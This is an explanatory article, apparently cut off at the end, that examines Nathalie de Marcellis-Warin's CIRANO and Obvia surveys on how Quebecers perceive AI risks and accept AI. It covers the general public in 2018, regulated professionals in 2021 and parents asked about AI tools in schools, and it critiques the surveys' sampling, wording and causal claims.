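# Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin on AI risk perception and social acceptability in Quebec

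## Who is Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, and how does she measure the perception of risk?

Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin is a professor at Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school, and heads CIRANO, a Montreal research centre. She studies how people judge dangers and how public decisions can take those judgments into account. Since 2011 she has led the CIRANO Barometer, a recurring survey of what Quebecers think about the risks, benefits and government handling of dozens of public issues. In her surveys on artificial intelligence, including one of parents about AI in schools, she uses ideas she had already applied to mines, vaccines and wind farms.

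All of this work uses the terms risk perception and social acceptability (*acceptabilité sociale*). Risk perception is a person's own judgment of how likely, serious and controllable a danger is, which may differ from an expert's estimate. Social acceptability is the collective judgment that a project or technology is legitimate and appropriate in its setting.

### Her posts and the bodies behind the surveys

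De Marcellis-Warin earned her doctorate at the École normale supérieure de Cachan, in France, where her field was management science and her speciality was risk management and insurance. She joined CIRANO as a postdoctoral researcher in 2000 and became vice-president in 2008 and president and chief executive in 2016, according to her CIRANO biography, *Nathalie De Marcellis-Warin*. Her fields there include the transport of hazardous materials and the safety of hospital care, and in 2008 she founded a patient safety network, RISQH.

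Her main post in AI is at Obvia, the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technologies, a Quebec-based research network where she is scientific director for measurement tools, monitoring and surveys. An older biography, *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin*, from the Montreal data-science institute IVADO, lists her as a co-founder of Obvia and a member of the committee behind the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI.

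CIRANO is a private non-profit centre that links university researchers with government and business. It is funded by membership fees, an infrastructure grant from the Quebec government, and the grants and research mandates that its teams win. Its members include banks, insurers, the utilities Hydro-Québec and Énergir, several ministries and most of Quebec's universities. CIRANO also lists an Obvia survey among its own projects, a barometer of the concerns and perceived benefits that people attach to AI. The project team includes de Marcellis-Warin, Christophe Mondin and Thierry Warin.

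Besides paying, the members contribute to the survey's content. In *Baromètre CIRANO 2025*, the latest edition, De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier (2025) thank CIRANO's partners for comments on the draft questionnaire, and they consult partners on which issues to add. A utility can therefore have a say in a survey with questions on new gas and electricity installations. Nothing suggests that this has biased the results, and the full questionnaire is published for anyone to check. The opinions in the publication are the authors' own, and CIRANO states that they do not represent its positions or those of its partners.

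### How the Barometer works

The data for the 2025 edition come from the online panel of the polling firm Léger. Between 25 and 28 August 2025, 1,004 of the 1,624 adults contacted completed the questionnaire in French or English, taking a little over 27 minutes on average. The firm picked panel members at random within quotas for region, age and sex. The answers are weighted to match the 2021 census on age, sex, region, mother tongue, schooling and the presence of children.

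A sample of this kind is representative in that it matches the population on those traits. It excludes people who never joined a panel, and weighting doesn't correct for other differences between panel members and everyone else. Panel members may well be more comfortable with computers, for example, which probably matters more for a question about smart watches than for one about the price of food.

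De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier say their sample under-represents two groups. Allophones, people whose mother tongue is neither French nor English, make up 13.9% of Quebec's population but only about 5% of the unweighted sample. People aged 75 and over make up 12% of adults but 6.3% of the sample, while those aged 65 to 74 are over-represented. Weighting corrects a group's share of the total without adding respondents, so percentages for allophones still rest on about 53 people and those for the oldest group on about 63, and could be off by a dozen points either way. They also treat a difference as significant at the 90% level. Where no real difference exists, about one comparison in ten will appear significant by chance, and the report contains hundreds of comparisons.

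The eight general editions date from June 2011, summer 2012, April 2013, October 2016, April 2018, August 2021, summer 2022 and August 2025. CIRANO describes the survey as an annual survey of 47 issues, but some editions are three years or more apart, and the 2025 list has 57 issues. Most issues stay on the list between editions so that the answers remain comparable. Before each edition, the researchers review similar surveys abroad, such as the Eurobarometer, and adjust the list. They removed nuclear power stations after Quebec's only one closed in December 2012, and added forest fires, food prices, access to public transport and homelessness in 2025.

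AI is not among the 57 issues. The closest are internet-connected objects, cyberattacks and the confidentiality of online data. A separate module in the 2025 questionnaire covers generative AI, with one question on familiarity and eleven statements about worry, work and daily life.

Because the editions are so far apart, the date of each one matters. The share of respondents who saw a great or very great risk in energy prices fell from 82% in the summer of 2022, when petrol cost nearly two dollars a litre, to 55% in 2025, when it cost around $1.60. Concern about the management of public projects rose from 9% to 16% over the same period. The 2025 interviews coincided with public hearings on SAAQclic, the troubled online platform of Quebec's automobile insurance board, at which several ministers testified. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier cite research on the "social amplification" of risk,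 according to which perceptions cannot be separated from the information circulating when people answer. A change between two editions may therefore reflect news coverage as much as any lasting shift in attitude.

### Five measures

| Measure | What respondents judge | Answers | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Which risks worry them most, for themselves and for Quebec | One or two choices | 10 broad categories |
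| Perceived risk | The level of risk for Quebec | 1 (negligible) to 5 (very great) | 57 issues |
| Trust | The government's ability to protect the population's well-being, health, safety and interests | 1 (none at all) to 5 (complete) | 57 issues |
| Perceived benefit | Collective gains for Quebec, such as jobs, wealth or quality of life | 1 (not at all beneficial) to 5 (very beneficial) | 22 issues |
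| Acceptability | Their own position, all things considered | 1 (very favourable) to 4 (completely opposed) | 22 issues |

Benefit and acceptability cover only 22 issues because nobody can sensibly rate the benefits of a flood or of terrorism.

Concern and perceived risk can give opposite impressions of the same subject. Only 9% of respondents put technological innovations, a category that includes connected objects, computer viruses and identity theft, among their top personal concerns, and only 6% put them among their top concerns for Quebec. Yet 55% rated the risk from cyberattacks as great or very great, and 56% said the same of the risk to data confidentiality. Respondents can choose only two top concerns, and the cost of living and hospitals usually rank highest, so a low rank for technology does not mean that people feel safe.

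On the acceptability scale, a lower score means more acceptance. The scale has no middle point, so a lukewarm respondent must lean one way or choose "don't know". It also records each person's own stance, whereas social acceptability in the full sense is a collective judgment that communities reach through argument and negotiation. A tally of individual positions is at best a proxy for that judgment.

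### What acceptability depends on

The model behind the Barometer has four factors. People accept a project more readily when they see benefits in it, when they perceive less risk, and when they trust the authorities to manage it. Their sources of information influence all of these perceptions. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier rely on earlier research which found that expected benefits sometimes count for more than the risks. To support the role of trust, they cite work on policies that impose burdens now in exchange for later gains, where people have to trust that the gains will come.

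Information is the loosest part of the model. The survey measures how much people use each source and how far they trust it. While 32% use social networks heavily, only 12% trust them; 20% rely heavily on independent experts, and 62% trust them. The influence of sources appears in particular cases, such as immigration, where respondents who rely heavily on experts are more likely to see benefits, even after controlling for schooling.

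They first test the model visually, with a chart that places each of the 22 issues by its average risk and average trust and uses bubble size to show perceived benefit. The issues that Quebecers oppose all have lower perceived benefits than those they favour, and all except cryptocurrencies combine high risk with low trust. Because the chart plots averages for each issue, it does not show whether the individuals who see benefits in a project are the same ones who accept it.

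For selected issues the authors therefore turn to a logit regression, a standard method for outcomes with two values, here favourable (1) or opposed (0). The method looks for the set of weights that best predicts each respondent's answer from his or her other answers:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × risk + b₂ × trust + b₃ × benefit + other traits

Here p is the probability that a person is favourable, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Each weight shows how the odds change when one factor changes and the others in the equation stay the same. Researchers usually convert each weight into an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the factor is associated with acceptance and below 1 if it is associated with opposition.

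The 2025 model for mining is an example of the output, though it predicts a slightly different outcome, which is whether respondents agree that Quebec should rely more on its mineral resources. In the survey, 72% agreed. The odds of agreeing are 3.6 times as high for people who see mining as beneficial as for those who see little or no benefit. They are 2.1 times as high for people who trust the government on mining as for those who do not, and 0.6 times as high for people who perceive a great risk as for those who perceive little. If someone had a 50% chance of agreeing, multiplying the odds by 3.6 would bring that chance to about 78%, so agreement would not be 3.6 times as likely.

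De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier conclude that support for more mining depends mainly on perceived benefits and less on trust. That order is plausible, but the 95% intervals are wide and overlap, running from 2.1 to 6.4 for benefits and from 1.3 to 3.5 for trust. The equation also includes acceptance of mining as a predictor, so it estimates how much perceived benefits add to support for more mining among people who already accept mining to the same degree. It doesn't explain why they accept it.

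### An example: internet-connected objects

Connected objects, such as smart watches, are the closest thing to AI among the 22 issues with a full set of scores. In 2025, their mean perceived risk was 2.87 out of 5, just under the middle of the scale, and their mean perceived benefit was 3.20. Trust in the government's management of them was 3.01, making them one of only five issues out of 57 to score above 3 on trust. Under the model, modest risk, somewhat larger benefits and comparatively good trust should produce moderate acceptance. The mean acceptability score was consistent with this, at 2.10, close to "moderately favourable".

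Of the respondents, 21% were very favourable, 44% moderately favourable, 20% moderately opposed and 5% completely opposed, while 10% did not know. In total, 65% were favourable. The mean excludes those who did not know: (21 × 1 + 44 × 2 + 20 × 3 + 5 × 4) / 90 = 2.10.

That exclusion matters a good deal for unfamiliar technologies. For nanotechnologies, 35% of respondents had no position and only 42% were favourable. Yet the mean risk (2.84) and benefit (3.19) of nanotechnologies are almost the same as those of connected objects, and their acceptability score (2.27) is not much lower, so the means alone would make the two technologies look about equally welcome.

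Wording also affected the answers. Respondents were fairly relaxed about the *use* of connected objects, but when the issue was the confidentiality of data online or through connected objects, mean risk rose to 3.73 and trust fell to 2.45. Both wordings cover the same devices, but the second is about what happens to the owner's data rather than what the devices do for their owner. A single acceptability score for "AI" could depend on wording in the same way.

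The data in this example do not show that more trust or more visible benefits would increase acceptance. The same people gave all the answers in one sitting, and the influence may run the other way, since someone who already likes a smart watch may rate its benefits high and its risks low for that reason. A third factor, such as a general enthusiasm for technology or confidence in institutions, may also raise trust, perceived benefits and acceptance together. A regression can account for such a factor only if the questionnaire measured it.

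The questionnaire probably strengthens the link between perceived benefits and acceptance. Respondents rate risks, then benefits, and then answer the acceptability question, which begins with a reminder that they have just evaluated both and asks where they stand "au final" (in the end). De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier take the close match as a sign that Quebecers answer coherently. That may partly explain it, but the question's wording also encourages coherent answers.

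Comparing editions of the survey also does not show whether perceived benefits or trust produce acceptance. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of respondents who saw immigration as beneficial fell from 53% to 32%, and opposition to it rose from 24% to 42%. Both changes fit the model, but the figures do not show which came first. The pattern did not hold for connected objects, where the share who saw benefits rose from 34% to 36% while the favourable share fell from 69% to 65%, though both changes were small. To test for causation, researchers would have to vary perceived benefits or trust, for instance by randomly assigning respondents different descriptions of the same technology and comparing their answers.

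## What have the public and professionals in Quebec told her surveys about AI?

Two of de Marcellis-Warin's surveys covered AI in some detail. The 2018 Barometer included an AI module for a representative sample of adults, and a 2021 study surveyed a self-selected group of Quebec's regulated professionals through an open invitation. Many respondents to both expected AI to change work, but they were less sure it would change their own jobs. Both surveys predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they record opinions from a time when AI mostly meant robots, driverless cars and software that few respondents had knowingly used.

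### The public in 2018

The Barometer team put its AI questions to 1,013 adults between 5 and 10 April 2018. Of these, 44% thought they knew what "artificial intelligence" meant, while 10% had no idea. Respondents also rated thirteen statements about what "the development of artificial intelligence and robots" would do. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier (2018), in *Baromètre CIRANO 2018*, reported these answers, in per cent:

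| The development of AI and robots… | Agree | Moderately agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| risks dehumanising some services | 65 | 21 | 10 | 4 |
| will directly change many workers' tasks | 61 | 28 | 9 | 3 |
| risks costing many workers their jobs | 53 | 29 | 15 | 3 |
| interests you | 45 | 34 | 19 | 2 |
| will make businesses perform better | 42 | 34 | 17 | 7 |
| worries you for Quebec | 35 | 28 | 31 | 6 |
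| worries you personally | 35 | 28 | 35 | 3 |
| will improve your daily life | 29 | 35 | 28 | 8 |
| will directly change your own tasks at work | 26 | 23 | 41 | 10 |
| is a positive development for society | 25 | 39 | 29 | 7 |
| will create jobs | 23 | 31 | 41 | 5 |
| is a solution to the current labour shortage | 21 | 34 | 38 | 7 |
| risks costing you your own job | 17 | 18 | 54 | 12 |

CIRANO's press release *Quebecers are less worried about their own job* concludes that Quebecers were "more curious than worried". That presumably rests on the 45% who were interested and the 35% who were worried, but people can be both, since someone who fears AI has good reason to follow it. More people disagreed than agreed that AI was a positive development for society. The release omits the most widely shared opinion, that AI could dehumanise services.

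The release also states that a majority expected AI to make companies more efficient, on the grounds that only 17% disagreed. That majority includes the 34% who moderately agreed. If moderate answers are counted the same way for worry, 63% of Quebecers were worried about AI.

The module's main result was that 53% thought many workers could lose their jobs to AI, but only 17% thought they could lose their own. The two answers are compatible, because if one worker in six lost a job to AI, that would be many workers. The percentages also appear to cover all respondents, including retired people with no job to lose, so fear among people in work was probably higher than 17%. The gap was specific to work, since people were as likely to be worried for themselves as for Quebec.

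In their slides *Baromètre CIRANO 2018 Étude de cas sur l'intelligence artificielle*, de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier (2018) note that people with a secondary-school diploma and those with a family income below $40,000 were significantly more likely to be worried about AI. Fear of losing one's own job was more common among people with a secondary (20%) or college diploma (19%) than among university graduates (11%), and among people with a family income below $80,000. This fear was highest among skilled and manual workers, at 27%.

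English speakers were more likely than French speakers to fear for their own job (22% against 15%), but this difference is less certain. If English speakers made up about a tenth of the sample, as they did in 2025, the 22% is based on roughly 100 people, and the seven-point gap could be due to chance. French speakers were more likely to expect AI to improve companies' performance (45%) than English speakers (33%) or people with another mother tongue (28%). The difference between men (51%) and women (34%) on that question was larger and is based on much bigger groups.

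Overall, 61% were willing to take training to adapt to the new technologies. The share rose with family income, from 54% below $40,000 to 71% above $80,000, and was 55% among skilled and manual workers. The people most likely to fear for their jobs were therefore among the least willing to retrain. They may have doubted that a course would help, or lacked the time, but the survey results don't show why.

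### What people wanted from government

Respondents also chose the actions that governments should take first in response to AI and robots, and could pick more than one:

| Action | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Help employees laid off because of new digital technologies | 54% |
| Protect personal data collected by connected objects and AI programs | 47% |
| Provide ethical oversight of AI development | 42% |
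| Fund companies to train their employees | 34% |
| Inform the public about new digital technologies and their advantages | 34% |
| Invest in research to support AI innovation | 25% |
| Set up digital education programmes | 16% |
| Not intervene at all | 6% |

Few Quebecers wanted no government action, although the question presupposed some. Respondents' top choice was help for laid-off workers, even though most did not expect to need it. Peignier said in the press release that support for this measure was "totally independent" of income, region, occupation, education and language. That claim is too strong, because a sample of about 1,000 would not reveal small differences between groups, but the result suggests that no group was far from the average.

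Four in ten Quebecers wanted AI development supervised on ethical grounds, at a time when hardly any country had a law on the subject. Ethical oversight was the third most popular choice in the survey, but the release mentions only help for workers, data protection and training funds.

### The definition of AI

The researchers defined AI for respondents as a computer program or robot "capable of reflecting and thinking for itself beyond its initial programming". Their examples were driverless vehicles, robots that help doctors make decisions, and home devices such as smart watches and heating controlled by smartphone. The definition appears in the slides but not in the AI chapter of the full report.

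The definition does not match its examples. It describes a machine that thinks for itself beyond its programming, which nothing on sale in 2018 clearly did, but one example is heating switched on from a phone, which need not involve any AI. Respondents who focused on the first half may have imagined an independent mind and worried more than the technology of the day warranted, while those who thought of the thermostat may have seen little reason to worry. The 35% who were worried and the 35% who were not may therefore have been judging different things.

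The examples in the definition probably influenced at least one answer. When respondents chose the sectors that would benefit most from AI, 62% picked home automation, ahead of manufacturing (60%) and medicine (56%), while only 19% picked banking and 14% insurance. The definition mentioned home devices and medical robots but not banks or insurers, although banks and insurers already used statistical models to detect fraud and price risks. Manufacturing had no example either, but the statements were about "AI and robots", and many people associate robots with factories. That wording also makes it hard to interpret the 53% who expected job losses, since some may have been thinking of assembly lines.

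Two fatal accidents involving driverless cars had occurred in the United States a few days before the survey, but 37% of respondents still wanted more of these cars. Those who did not were more worried about AI, scoring 3.2 on a five-point scale of personal worry against 2.74 for supporters, and less willing to hand some of their tasks to an AI or robot (40% against 70%). De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier suggest that these differences may explain the opposition. It's just as possible that the accidents made some people warier of both driverless cars and AI.

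The published module has no questions or statements about losing human control over AI or about a catastrophe caused by it, although its definition mentions a machine that outgrows its programming. Someone who feared such a machine could only agree that AI "worries" them, and someone who feared for their privacy or pension could give the same answer. The 2018 results therefore do not show whether few or many Quebecers had catastrophic risks in mind.

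### Why the 2025 technology questions cannot fill the gap

The three issues closest to AI in the 2025 Barometer were also on the 2018 list, which allows a comparison across the arrival of generative AI. The share of Quebecers who saw a great or very great risk was:

| Issue | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality of data online or through connected objects | 55% | 56% |
| Cyberattacks | 48% | 55% |
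| Use of connected objects | 26% | 26% |

Of the three items, only concern about cyberattacks changed by more than chance would explain. These results don't show whether Quebecers' views on AI changed much, because data leaks and smart watches don't necessarily involve AI. Opinions on both could stay the same while opinions on chatbots changed completely. Concern about cyberattacks may have risen because of AI-assisted fraud or simply because of a few well-publicised hacks. None of the three items covers what most troubled people in 2018, the loss of human contact and of jobs.

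The broad category of "technological innovations" is also a poor substitute. In 2018, 15% of respondents placed it among their two main personal concerns, and the share fell to 9% in 2025, when generative AI was in wide use. Neither AI nor employment is among the examples respondents see for the category. In 2018, only 9% of manual workers named it, compared with 31% of workers in science and technology, although manual workers were the group most afraid of losing their jobs to AI.

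The 2025 questionnaire had a separate module on generative AI, which is closer to the subject, but the 2025 report has no chapter on the answers. In the introduction, de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier treat AI as part of the setting in which people form their opinions. They cite the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, the province's innovation council, on how generative AI makes it easier to produce fake images and cloned voices and to spread false information. Fewer than half of their respondents felt able to identify disinformation. AI could therefore have influenced any answer in the Barometer, including those about hospitals and immigration, but this doesn't show what people think of AI itself.

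### Professionals in 2021

In Quebec, a "professional" is legally a member of one of 46 professional orders, which regulate occupations such as nursing, law, accounting and engineering to protect the public. The orders' umbrella body, the Conseil interprofessionnel du Québec, commissioned a study of how their members used digital technology and what they thought of AI. For the study, *Les pratiques numériques des professionnels au Québec*, de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin (2021) combined an online survey with group discussions and interviews involving about fifty people.

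The orders passed on the survey invitation through newsletters, members' websites and mailing lists between November 2020 and mid-February 2021. The researchers had discussed a target response of 8%, but only 3,052 of 407,773 members, or 0.75%, completed the survey. The sample is self-selected, and de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin say it is not representative. They weighted the answers using the known membership of the orders and its distribution by region, which prevents one large group of respondents from dominating the totals. But members who spent twenty minutes on an online questionnaire about digital technology are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignored the invitation, so the percentages are best read as describing the respondents.

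Of these professionals, 12% said that their organisation used AI to help with decisions, 60% said that it did not, and 28% did not know. The share who did not know was highest in health and human relations, at 33%, compared with 22% in law, administration and business and 22% in engineering, planning and science. These figures do not show what share of organisations use AI, because a hospital with hundreds of professionals can appear in the data many times and a small firm only once. Respondents also could not report AI that they did not recognise. People in the discussion groups complained that suppliers and the media used "algorithm", "automation" and "artificial intelligence" almost interchangeably.

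Respondents were more likely to agree that AI would make organisations perform better (68%) than that it would improve their own practice (56%). Most (59%) also agreed that it would transform their practice, while 12% disagreed and 30% had no opinion. They were almost evenly divided on handing some tasks to a robot or an AI system, with 38% willing, 41% unwilling and 21% undecided.

The discussions revealed motives other than fear behind that 41%. Some participants believed on principle that a professional may use a tool but should never hand over a task entirely, because the professional remains responsible for the result. Others knew the systems of the time well enough to doubt that they could work unsupervised. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin add that many respondents had probably never faced the situation and answered cautiously.

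Health professionals in the discussions used standardised questionnaires that produced a recommendation, and pointed out that patients might adjust their answers to get the treatment they wanted. Human resources advisers saw the appeal of software that sorts hundreds of applications, but worried that a system trained on past hiring decisions would repeat the biases in those decisions. Accountants estimated that at most a quarter of their tasks had an automated component. They thought Quebec had yet to complete ordinary automation and was still many steps away from AI.

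De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin summarise this outlook by describing AI as "vague and distant" for most professionals. In the executive summary, they call this perception justified because the necessary expertise, data and rules were far from being in place. That judgment soon became outdated. ChatGPT appeared about nineteen months after the summary, and any professional with a browser could use it without waiting for an employer or professional order to prepare. Answers given in early 2021 about delegating tasks to "a robot" are therefore a poor guide to how the same people would respond to a chatbot that drafts letters.

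### Dependence on technology suppliers

In the study's executive summary, de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin report that 38% of professionals feared for their independence from suppliers of digital technology and services. The body that commissioned the study put the figure at one in two in the headline of a 2021 press release, *Un professionnel sur deux a des craintes concernant son indépendance professionnelle*. The release describes its results as preliminary and does not explain how it reached that number, so 38% is the better figure.

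The question was about digital technology in general, but the worries behind it also apply to AI tools. Participants described suppliers that sell equipment, maintenance and services as a package, and systems so incompatible with those of competitors that switching becomes difficult. Many professionals felt that they did not know enough to judge what they were buying, and wanted their professional orders to help by validating or certifying tools. An accountant or a nurse remains answerable for a decision even when the software behind it belongs to someone else and its workings are secret. This problem is more specific than the general worry recorded in 2018.

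In *Rehausser le niveau de connaissances et de compétences en IA*, a viewpoint chapter in a volume on skills and the labour market, de Marcellis-Warin (2022) presents better knowledge of AI and stronger skills as conditions for its successful adoption. The 2021 results are consistent with a lack of knowledge, since more than a quarter of respondents could not say whether their organisation used AI. They don't show that knowledge leads to adoption, because people also learn about AI by working with it.

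### More recent surveys by others

Two surveys from 2025, neither of them de Marcellis-Warin's, provide more recent data on opinion and use since generative AI arrived. NETendances, a long-running survey of digital habits by a centre at Université Laval, found that 52% of Quebec's internet users had used generative AI. Among people who knew of AI, 90% had at least one fear about it. In late 2025 her research network, Obvia, surveyed 4,595 unionised workers. This sample is more than four times the size of a Barometer sample, but it doesn't represent Quebec's whole workforce because it excludes the self-employed, managers and everyone else without a union.

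Much of the difference between the 90% with at least one fear about AI and the 35% who were worried in 2018 comes from how the answers were counted, so the figures don't show that fear has more than doubled. The 90% includes anyone troubled by a single danger, whereas the 35% agreed with a general statement that AI worried them. Counted the newer way, the 2018 figure would be at least 65%, the share who agreed with the statement about dehumanised services. The remaining gap could reflect a real increase, a longer list of dangers to choose from, or the exclusion of people who did not know of AI.

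The figures on use are also hard to compare. The 12% from 2021 are professionals who reported decision-support systems in their organisations, while the 52% from 2025 are internet users who had ever used generative AI themselves, for any purpose. Generative AI has clearly spread since 2021, but the difference between these two figures doesn't measure how fast.

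## When do parents accept AI in schools, and what does that show about social acceptability?

Most parents who took part in a survey in late 2024 accepted AI tools in Quebec's schools, but with reservations. Quebec's education ministry had commissioned Obvia, working with CIRANO, to find out how acceptable parents found such tools. Parents said whether they agreed to each of two specific tools after reading a description, again after a list of expected benefits, and again after an account of the safeguards. In *Intelligence artificielle en milieu scolaire*, de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin (2025) conclude that social acceptability among parents was already high, but they also report that about one parent in nine refused every time.

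### Who answered

Federations of parents' committees and an association of private-school parents sent out the survey link from October 2024. To get more responses, the ministry mentioned the survey in December in a message to the heads of school service centres and school boards, and in an internal message. The questionnaire was completed by 3,264 people. EPCAQ's *Invitation to participate in an online survey*, the version for English-speaking parents, promised anonymity and described participation as "voluntary and unrestricted".

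The sample is therefore self-selected, like that of the 2021 survey of professionals, and its size doesn't correct for that. Parents who read association mailings are probably more involved in school life than most, which may raise their trust in teachers. Committed opponents of AI also had a reason to answer. Ministry employees with children at school could have joined the sample through the internal message, and they may well trust the ministry more than other parents do. The results don't show which of these influences was strongest. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin call the study exploratory, yet they often write "Quebec parents" when they mean the respondents.

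Among these respondents, 82.9% said they knew what AI was and 30.6% regularly used generative AI, but 21.7% had no idea what the term "generative AI" meant.

### Benefits, risks and trust

Parents rated the importance of six possible benefits. They gave the most weight to spotting struggling pupils early and supporting pupils with disabilities or learning difficulties, and less to live help with homework. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin combined the six ratings into a score and divided the scale into three equal parts. They label the top part a strong benefit, and 65.3% of parents scored in it.

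That figure mixes how much parents value an aim with how far they expect AI to achieve it. Every statement described a worthwhile aim and was followed by the question "Is it important?" A parent could rate help for disabled pupils as very important while doubting that software would provide it.

Parents also rated seven risks, each for likelihood and for severity. Four concerned school data:

- a public leak
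- inaccurate records
- a faulty analysis that sends parents a misleading message
- a faulty analysis that predicts a pass for a child who is struggling

Another risk was career or study advice that ignores the child's own wishes. The remaining two were damage to contact between pupils and teachers, and a loss of teachers' autonomy and professional judgment. Between 65% and 75% of parents rated each risk "possible" or "certain", and between 65% and 85% considered it very or extremely serious. The two risks about teachers stood out because a quarter of parents thought they were certain.

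On the combined risk score, 5.9% of parents saw a low risk, 61.2% a medium risk and 32.8% a high risk. Women were more likely than men to see a high risk, and residents of the Quebec City area were less likely to than other parents. Together, the two scores show that at least 59% of respondents saw both a strong benefit and a medium or high risk, so accepting AI in schools did not generally mean thinking it safe.

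None of the seven risks concerns learning itself, so a parent whose main worry was that children would cheat, or would let a chatbot do their thinking, could not record it, although ChatGPT was already two years old. The list did include data risks, and one soon materialized. According to the Canadian Teachers' Federation, CTF/FCE (2026), a cyberattack on a company in December 2024 exposed the data of about four million pupils, parents and teachers in twenty Canadian school boards, including grades, medical information and social insurance numbers. The attack probably came too late to influence many answers, but parents had rated this kind of event as likely and serious.

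On trust, parents answered yes or no to eight questions about how teachers, schools and government institutions would handle school data and AI tools. The table gives the share who answered yes:

| Trusted to… | Teachers | Schools | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep school data secure | 77.6% | 74.4% | 65.9% |
| be transparent about how they use the data | 78% | 69.2% | 53% |
| develop fair technologies and services | not asked | 67.3% | 53% |

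In de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin's figures, a majority of parents trusted the government on all three points, although it ranked last on each and nearly half of parents doubted its transparency and fairness. These figures don't support the statement in their overview that parents place very little trust in government institutions.

Teachers are also the people 73% of parents turn to with questions about education, while 19.5% use social networks. Many parents therefore feared that AI would weaken the role of the people they trusted most. Only parents took part, so the teachers' own opinions are missing. *Multi-stakeholder perspective on responsible artificial intelligence and acceptability in education* (Karran, Charland and colleagues, 2025) covers students, teachers and parents together, which makes it a better basis for judging what a whole school would accept.

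### Two tools, three questions

In the first scenario, pupils receive an application that gives them personalised tutoring. In the second, an "intelligent" dashboard helps teachers with daily tasks and analyses the class for learning problems. These were the first and last answers, in per cent:

| Answer | Tutoring, first | Tutoring, last | Dashboard, first | Dashboard, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
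| Yes, without reservation | 24.9 | 37.2 | 25.6 | 41.4 |
| Yes, with reservations | 54.8 | 44.4 | 50.9 | 38.5 |
| Total yes | 79.7 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 79.8 |
| No | 16.8 | 15.0 | 18.8 | 15.9 |
| Don't know | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The information seems to have reassured parents already in favour far more than it persuaded others. For the tutoring application, the number who agreed without reservation rose by 400, but the total in favour rose by only 60. For the dashboard, the increases were 514 and 108. At first, 662 parents did not agree to the tutoring application, including those who didn't know, and the net gain of 60 equals 9% of that group. The equivalent for the dashboard is 14%. These are net changes, so some parents may have moved towards refusal while others moved away from it.

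Even at the end, the most common answer about the tutoring application was a yes with reservations. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin count such answers as acceptance, which is reasonable as long as the reservations are not forgotten. A parent who agrees on condition that no data leaves the school may well refuse the product the school actually buys.

Parents were initially slightly less favourable to the dashboard than to the tutoring application, even though the dashboard comes closest to offering the benefit they valued most, early detection of difficulties. Perhaps they disliked software analysing a whole class, or worried about its effect on the teacher's judgment. Their ratings of general benefits did not predict which tool they would prefer.

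Parents also gave an answer after being told about the benefits and before being told about the safeguards, but de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin publish figures only for the first and last steps. The tables therefore don't show which kind of information changed parents' minds. A ministry would want to know, because the promised safeguards added nothing to acceptance if the benefits alone changed minds, and advertising the benefits would be largely wasted effort if the safeguards did.

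A more basic weakness is that the study had no control group. Every parent read the same information in the same order and answered the same question three times. Repeating the question after each favourable passage may suggest that a yes is expected, and some people will oblige. But people also like to appear consistent, which could have kept some parents from changing their answers, so the information could have had a larger effect than the study measured. Researchers could separate these influences by giving some parents neutral text, some the benefits alone and some the safeguards alone.

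The favourable passages came without the opposing arguments that a teachers' union or a worried parent would make in a real debate. Parents had already thought about the dangers, since they rated the seven risks before reading the scenarios. Still, the small gains show how parents responded to one side's case, and they might disappear if parents also heard the other side. The study could have included another group that read the case against the tools.

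### The parents who always refused

Of the 3,264 respondents, 356 (10.9%) chose "No" at all three steps in both scenarios. They made up about seven in ten of the parents who still refused each tool at the last step. They saw fewer benefits than other parents, and nearly one in five rated all seven risks as both certain and extremely serious. Parents who lived outside the Montreal and Quebec City areas were over-represented in this group, as were those with only primary or secondary schooling.

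Schooling doesn't explain parents' attitudes in any simple way. Parents with only primary or secondary schooling were more likely than others to refuse everything, but they were also more likely to see a low risk in AI at school.

Members of the group were more likely than other respondents to say that they knew precisely what AI and generative AI were, yet half of them had never used a tool such as ChatGPT, compared with nearly a third of all respondents. Some of these parents surely overrated their knowledge. But a parent doesn't need to have used a chatbot to decide that a child's marks and difficulties should stay out of commercial software. Others may have avoided the tools because of what they had read about them.

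Of the 356 parents, 241 (67.7%) answered "No" to all eight trust questions. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin call trust the keystone of social acceptability. Without it, they argue, parents may find even the most rigorous governance measures insufficient and may see transparency as a mere device.

At first sight, the numbers support them. Only 258 respondents trusted nobody on any point (another passage gives 257), and 241 of them, or 93.4%, refused at every step. Among the other 3,006 respondents, 115, or 3.8%, did so. Parents who trusted nobody were thus about 24 times as likely to refuse at every step.

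The published counts also allow a stricter test, which compares the distrustful refusers with the other refusers. At the first step, 549 parents refused the tutoring application. Of these, 241 trusted nobody and never changed their answer, while nearly all of the other 308 trusted someone on something. By the last step, the number of other refusers had fallen to 249, a net drop of 19%. For the dashboard, it fell from 371 to 277, or by 25%. A little trust seems to make persuasion possible but not likely, since roughly three-quarters or more of these other refusals remained despite the benefits and safeguards.

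Even this comparison may overstate the role of trust. As with the Barometer, respondents' views of AI may influence their trust rather than the reverse, because the trust questions were about data that the AI tools would use. Some respondents may also have answered "No" to every question because the questionnaire annoyed them. That would produce a very strong correlation without showing anything about how trust works.

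Parents were also judging safeguards that existed only as written descriptions. A parent who doesn't trust the school or the ministry has little reason to believe a description of how they will behave. The same parent might respond differently to a safeguard that had worked for a year and that anyone could check. The survey supports the narrow claim that written assurances do not win over people who trust none of the institutions involved. It does not show that governance must wait for trust, and working safeguards may be one way institutions earn it.

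### Is refusal a communication problem?

De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin call the parents who lack trust a "priority segment" for stronger communication and support, to "overcome resistance" and encourage social acceptability. Several Quebec scholars had objected to this way of thinking years earlier, in disputes over wind farms, mines and shale gas.

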